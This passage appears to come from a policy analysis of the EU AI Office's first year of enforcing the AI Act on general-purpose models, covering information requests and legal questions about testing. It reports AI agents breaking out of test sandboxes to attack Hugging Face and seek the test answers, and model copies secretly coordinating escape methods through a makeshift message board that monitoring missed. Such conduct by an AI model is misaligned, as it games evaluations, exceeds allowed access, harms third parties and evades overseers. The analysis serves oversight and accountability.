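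On 10 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. This was more than three months after Anthropic's offer and about five months after the preview. Neither ENISA nor the UK institute, despite the institute's larger staff and longer experience, got Mythos 5.1, the latest version at the time.

ENISA seems to have had much less trouble with OpenAI. Regnier said the same day that the agency had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). OpenAI had published Astra's system card on 3 September, so ENISA received the model within about a week of its release, and possibly before it.

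The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, which had to deal with American restrictions on Mythos and hadn't released the model to the general public. It is also unclear whether ENISA got a version of Astra with fewer safeguards than the one customers use, and a week is less impressive if it didn't.

ENISA almost certainly got access to Mythos through negotiation, not through an evaluation under Article 92, which gives the Commission the legal power to test a model. Anthropic made its offer in May, before the Commission gained that power on 2 August, although ENISA's access became public less than six weeks after that date. Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with the company and didn't mention a formal decision.

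The procedure doesn't fit well either. Article 92 gives the power to conduct evaluations to the Commission, and ENISA is a separate agency. The Office had also sent its first formal requests for information only in late August, which left little time for it to find the answers insufficient and then test the model, the route Mondaq describes. The Office can skip that route for systemic risks, so the timing alone doesn't rule out a formal evaluation.

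The new power may still have helped. In her June reply to a parliamentary question prompted by Mythos, Virkkunen pointed out that access to models would become mandatory where necessary from August. Anthropic therefore had a reason to agree to acceptable terms before the Commission imposed its own. This would fit Ayres and Braithwaite's argument that a regulator with a strong power of last resort seldom has to use it. The easing of the American restrictions could explain the timing just as well.

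In a negotiation, the company can choose which version to provide and refuse terms it dislikes. ENISA may also have a different purpose in testing. Its job is to help protect European networks, so it might use Mythos to look for weaknesses in European software without examining whether Anthropic had assessed the model's risks properly. Its findings could still be useful to the AI Office, particularly on cyberattacks, but would be of little use on biological weapons or manipulation.

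Even Article 92 might not have given the Commission access to Mythos 5.1. Providers' duties under the Act apply to models they place on the EU market, and a company that offers a model only to selected institutions elsewhere could argue that it hasn't done so. According to etailment, the Commission declined to comment on particular model versions or their availability in the EU.

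## What the first year of supervision shows

ENISA negotiated access to Mythos, and the AI Office had to work in much the same way from August 2025 until August 2026, when it gained the power to compel answers.

### A year of talks

The Commission announced in advance that the AI Office would spend the year working closely with providers to help them comply, particularly those that followed the Code, EUbusiness reported. The Office mainly used technical compliance dialogues, which are informal exchanges with a provider about how it meets its duties. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" for assessing compliance and clarifying questions. The Office expected to hold at least as many dialogues after August 2026, and to use its formal powers where they weren't enough.

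Ayres and Braithwaite also want regulators to begin with persuasion, but to keep harsher measures in reserve. The Office had no such measures that year. A company that gave a vague answer risked annoying its future enforcer but didn't risk a fine. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the approach in this period as "very cooperative". His account is good evidence of the tone of the talks, but providers have little reason to complain about too little pressure.

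The dialogues were the main activity of the first year, but they are also the hardest to assess because there appears to be no public account of what the Office asked in a particular dialogue or what a company changed afterwards. They may have led to better tests and safeguards that outsiders don't know about, or they may have consisted mostly of companies explaining what they were already doing.

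According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, the Commission intended to rely on qualified alerts from the scientific panel until its own powers began. This would have given it a source of warnings other than the providers. But the Commission didn't appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, so for ten of the twelve months the panel had no members to send alerts.

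The Commission could still act under other laws. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into X over the Grok AI tool under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Help Net Security reports that manipulated sexually explicit images and possible child sexual abuse material had appeared on the platform. Officials didn't need a company report to learn about those images because they were on a public website, whereas a worrying test result inside a laboratory is much harder to discover.

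### The first formal requests

In July 2026, think tanks, members of the European Parliament and dozens of AI experts signed an open letter urging the AI Office to use its new powers as soon as concerns arose, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. About three weeks after the powers took effect, the Office sent its first formal requests for information.

The Commission almost certainly first used its powers on 24 August, the date Mätzler gives. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Virkkunen had already said that the Commission had used them for the first time that week in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*, published on 1 September, says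 Virkkunen posted about the Act's enforcement the previous weekend, which began on 29 August.

The requests covered two subjects. On safety and security, the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models

- how they protect their models, both digitally and physically, so that neither people nor an AI can steal them,
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and
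- how they monitor the use of a model once it is available to the public.

The question about evaluators is directly relevant to self-assessment because the Code lets a company choose its own evaluators and, in some cases, proceed without any. If the Office asks every leading developer how this works in practice, it can compare their answers and see, for example, whether one company gives evaluators three days and another gives them a month.

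Virkkunen told Euractiv that not every provider received these questions, because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with some of them for months. She didn't name the recipients. The explanation is reasonable if the dialogues had already produced the same information. Under this approach, though, a company could perhaps avoid a formal request by cooperating, and an informal answer may be harder to punish if it is wrong.

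The second subject was copyright, on which more than 30 companies received requests. According to Virkkunen, they were developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv had reported earlier that many companies gave only sketchy information about their data or none at all. The recipients included Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Code has only a little over twenty signatories, so some recipients must not have signed it.

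Some of the 30 may not have been breaking the law. A provider whose model was on the market before August 2025 has until August 2027 to comply, so a missing summary could just mean that the deadline hasn't passed. But the number does show that the dialogues, which depended on companies' willingness to talk, failed where companies didn't reply.

This half of the exercise also needed very little technical capacity, because anyone can check whether a company has published a document. To judge whether the document describes the training data accurately, the Office would need the company's records or some way to detect particular works in the model.

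In May 2026, Lawfare raised the question of whether the Office would use information requests routinely or only in exceptional cases. The Office made more than 30 in the first month, which suggests routine use, at least for copyright.

### What a "simple" request obliges a company to do

According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for AI systems under the Office's exclusive supervision, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading answer. If the Commission makes the request by formal decision, it can also fine the company for an incomplete answer.

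Requests about models come under Article 91, and Mondaq gives a stricter account of these, saying a provider can be fined for ignoring one. This matches Article 101, which makes no exception for simple requests. Agence Europe also reported that Virkkunen told the European Parliament in June that answering requests for information would become mandatory in August. Euractiv describes a more gradual procedure, in which companies are legally obliged to answer but risk a fine for silence only after the Commission sends a second request.

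The accounts are consistent if the Commission has the power to fine a provider that doesn't reply but has chosen to warn it first. A provider should therefore treat a simple request about a model as binding. It can probably count on a second letter before a fine if it doesn't reply, but not if it lies.

### Break-ins during tests

By the time the Office sent these requests, two companies had admitted that their models had attacked outsiders. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI began an internal test of how well its models could exploit security flaws. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, an agent (a model that can take actions on a computer) found an unknown flaw in the software around the test, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions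 by the agent.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it published a notice on 16 July and reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the break-in.

Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had got into other organisations' live systems. These attacks were less sophisticated and relied on weak passwords and unprotected access points. The models had internet access because of a configuration error, which KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* attributes to Irregular, a company that runs such tests with Anthropic.

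A regulator would have struggled to find the Anthropic incidents by sampling the company's records. If each incident took up one run, a random sample of 1,000 of the 140,000 runs would have had about a 2 percent chance of including at least one of the three incidents. The Office would have had to read nearly 29,000 runs for an even chance. Searching the network logs for internet traffic would have worked much better, but the Office would have needed a reason to look and permission to see the logs.

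A company also can't report what it hasn't noticed. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* summarises a talk by two OpenAI employees at a security conference in August. Copies of the models had used an internal software system as a message board and shared ways of breaking out of the test. The monitoring meant to catch such behaviour missed it, and OpenAI learned of it roughly two months later through an unrelated outage. After OpenAI removed the board, a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days, and the renewed activity eventually led to the Hugging Face incident.

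A fine for concealment, however large, would have made no difference during those two months. A duty to monitor more carefully might have.

### How the AI Office found out

In a remark published by The Next Web on 28 July, the lawmaker Brando Benifei complained that an agent had compromised another company's systems "and we learned of it from a corporate blog". Three days later, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had privately informed the Commission of the incidents before they became public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

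Benifei and the officials could both be right, because Benifei sits in the Parliament and a confidential notice to the Commission wouldn't normally reach him. In OpenAI's case, the officials presumably meant that they knew before the company's own announcement on 21 July, since Hugging Face had already made the attack itself public. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) also states that OpenAI disclosed the events to the AI Office.

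If so, Benifei's criticism is fairer about the public than about the regulator. OpenAI gave the AI Office the information when the Office could neither demand it nor fine the company for withholding it. That counts in favour of the first year's cooperative approach, but OpenAI also had little to gain from silence. Its role could well have come out anyway, because Hugging Face had the attacker's traces and had called in the police.

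The dates that would show whether OpenAI met the Code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach aren't public.

OpenAI was less forthcoming about other cases. On 11 September, independent security researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. They alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. A Commission spokesperson then confirmed that OpenAI hadn't filed an incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The company also hadn't filed one about a German-language website that its agents had used as an improvised discussion forum.

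| Incident | Who brought it to light | What the AI Office received from the company |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected it, and OpenAI, which identified its models | A report |
| Three organisations | Anthropic, from its own test records | Private notice |
| RubyGems | Independent researchers | No incident report |

It isn't clear that OpenAI broke the law by not reporting the RubyGems case. The Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but Euractiv points out that it doesn't define precisely how serious an incident has to be. OpenAI says its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the allegation about security flaws. If that is right, there may have been no serious incident to report.

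But OpenAI made that judgement about its own agents, and the Office learned of the case without receiving a report that would have let it disagree. Euractiv suspects that the company reads the reporting duty narrowly. The Commission had warned the industry earlier that month to take incident reporting seriously. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed further cases of unexpected behaviour by its models and introduced an internal procedure for reporting such cases faster. This could give the Office more information, although the company still decides what to include.

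The RubyGems case is the best evidence so far for letting outsiders report problems. The European Commission says the AI Office now also has a complaint tool for people and organisations to report alleged infringements of the Act. The RubyGems researchers published their findings instead, which also worked, but the Office received them four months after the event.

### The follow-up requests

At the end of July, Commission officials expected more information from OpenAI and Anthropic and said they would see whether a more formal step was necessary. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays the Euronews report in detail.

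This finding matters more than most public statements about enforcement, because it means that someone in the Office read what the companies had chosen to provide and concluded that it lacked something the Office needed to know. The Office hasn't explained what was missing. The companies may have left out something embarrassing, or they may have answered a slightly different question from the one officials cared about.

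News reports differ on when the requests were sent. Bloomberg reports that the Commission approached the two companies in October. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes speeches by Virkkunen from 9 and 14 October that list security, external evaluation and monitoring of use, the same topics as the August letters. On security, Virkkunen also mentioned whether models run in environments they can't break out of. KultureGeek reports two requests to each company. The Office probably sent general questions in August and more specific ones about the incidents in October, but no official has confirmed this. By 9 October, news agencies were naming OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients, as in cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

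Bloomberg's sources said the Commission wanted to know more about the break-ins and whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. According to KultureGeek, the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. Asking for the number of incidents is sensible after RubyGems. If a company reports three incidents and a fourth later comes to light, the Commission can ask whether the company knew about it, and a false answer is grounds for a fine.

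Hardwareluxx points out that nobody has said publicly whether these were simple requests or requests by formal decision.

Euronews reported that the scientific panel's experts, whom Virkkunen met in October, were worried that leading companies were investing in ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and thought that many incidents might go unreported. The experts presumably know more than the public about how such tests work, but they were expressing a concern and gave no count of unreported incidents. In an interview around the same time, Virkkunen said that companies that call their systems very dangerous may be doing it partly for marketing, but that if they mean it, they shouldn't put the systems on the market.

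### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a good legal answer, because Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape from a test environment as putting it into service.

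A Commission official told Euronews anonymously that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison is a good argument for having such a rule, but a weaker argument that the Act already contains it. The exemption depends on whether an activity takes place before or after a model goes on the market, and damage in the EU doesn't obviously change that. Hardwareluxx notes that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent attacking a real company is certainly operating outside the laboratory, but "testing in real-world conditions" more naturally describes a planned trial than an escape.

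The Commission has a better argument in the OpenAI case. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. The provider of a released model must secure it and report serious incidents, and it would be odd if those duties stopped applying whenever the provider tested the model again.

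This may also explain why lawyers who have studied the incident disagree about the reporting duty. Küsters treats the escaped model as unreleased and concludes that there was no clear channel for reporting the incident to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the incident was reportable, but that future ones may not be. Both views have some merit because the break-in involved one released model and one unreleased one. A future incident involving only an unreleased model would be a harder case for the Commission.

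Bloomberg's sources mention another possible ground, that the break-ins amounted to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, the company broke the rules by failing to foresee what its models might do, and the escape is evidence of that failure. KultureGeek gives the legal basis as Article 55, whose duty to assess and reduce risks covers a model's development as well as its use. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The argument is promising against a company that already has such a model on the market, but weaker against a new company whose first model escapes before release, because that company may not yet be a provider under the Act.

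The outcome greatly affects how much the AI Office depends on providers. Companies do their most dangerous tests before release, often on versions with the fewest safeguards. If Scannell is right, a company whose unreleased model breaks into someone's systems can decide whether to tell the Office. More staff and better tests wouldn't help, because the Office would have no legal claim to the information and might first learn of the break-in from the Model Report.

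Küsters suggests that the Commission clarify, in the Code or in guidance on Article 55, how companies should report incidents that occur in pre-release tests. He compares the problem to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. A clarification would help companies that want to comply, but guidance can't extend the Act to activities it exempts. If a court agreed with Scannell, only legislators could close the gap.

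### Formal proceedings, planned but not opened

On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies". KultureGeek dates the replies to 24 November, but other reports don't confirm this. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), published on 6 December, had no further news, and the proceedings hadn't begun by then.

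Opening proceedings would mean that the Commission considered the replies serious enough to continue, not that either company had broken the Act. The proceedings could end with a fine, binding commitments or no action.

The delay is hard to interpret. If the replies arrived on 24 November, a decision in December would be quick. The Commission also has to settle its legal theory about testing, and it would rather not see that theory fail in its first case. Opening proceedings is also politically risky, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. These would be the first proceedings under the new rules, and they would target two of the best-known American AI developers. Any of these factors could explain a postponement to January.

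The absence of fines doesn't mean much yet either. According to Lawfare, the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok, AliExpress, Meta and others in the first year of enforcing the Digital Services Act but fined none of them in that time. Lawfare argues that these early cases still mattered because platforms that had treated compliance as a formality began to take it more seriously. The Commission is on a similar course four months into enforcing the rules on general-purpose AI models.

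### Better questions, answered by the same companies

One can read this record as confirmation that the AI Office still relies on what companies disclose. The first news of the three incidents in the table came from the victim, the company responsible or independent researchers, never from the Office's own monitoring. The Office followed up by asking the companies for more documents. The Commission's spokesperson said that it had "only" sent these two companies requests for information, which suggests that it hasn't used its power to test their models in connection with the break-ins.

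The other reading is that the Office has stopped accepting whatever companies choose to send. It issued formal requests three weeks after it got the power to do so, contacted companies that had ignored its informal questions, rejected two companies' voluntary documents as inadequate and is apparently preparing proceedings. A regulator captured by companies, in Carpenter and Moss's sense, would be unlikely to treat two of the Code's most prominent signatories this way.

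The second reading is right about the Office's willingness to act, but the first is right about its information. A formal request lets the Office choose the question and punish a false answer, but the company still writes the answer, and the Office can check it only against another record. For the Hugging Face break-in, that record is unusually good because the victim reconstructed thousands of the intruder's actions and has no reason to protect OpenAI. The three organisations in the Anthropic case may have logs too. On how many other incidents there were, the Office has little besides the companies' own searches.

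The timing also makes it hard to generalise from the Office's conduct. Two high-profile incidents became public in the weeks before the powers took effect, and the Commission's response drew international attention. It is unclear whether the Office would pursue a routine discrepancy in a Model Report as thoroughly.

The OpenAI cases don't provide a reliable estimate of the reporting rate. The company formally reported the break-in at Hugging Face but not the incidents involving RubyGems and the German-language website. The two unreported cases may not have met the legal threshold, and nobody outside the company knows how many others there were. A few known incidents also can't show which of the detection rates in the deterrence example is closer to the truth, because that calculation depends on the flaws nobody has found.

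All the known incidents also left evidence outside the company responsible, so they can't show how the Office would learn that a model had deliberately failed a biology test.
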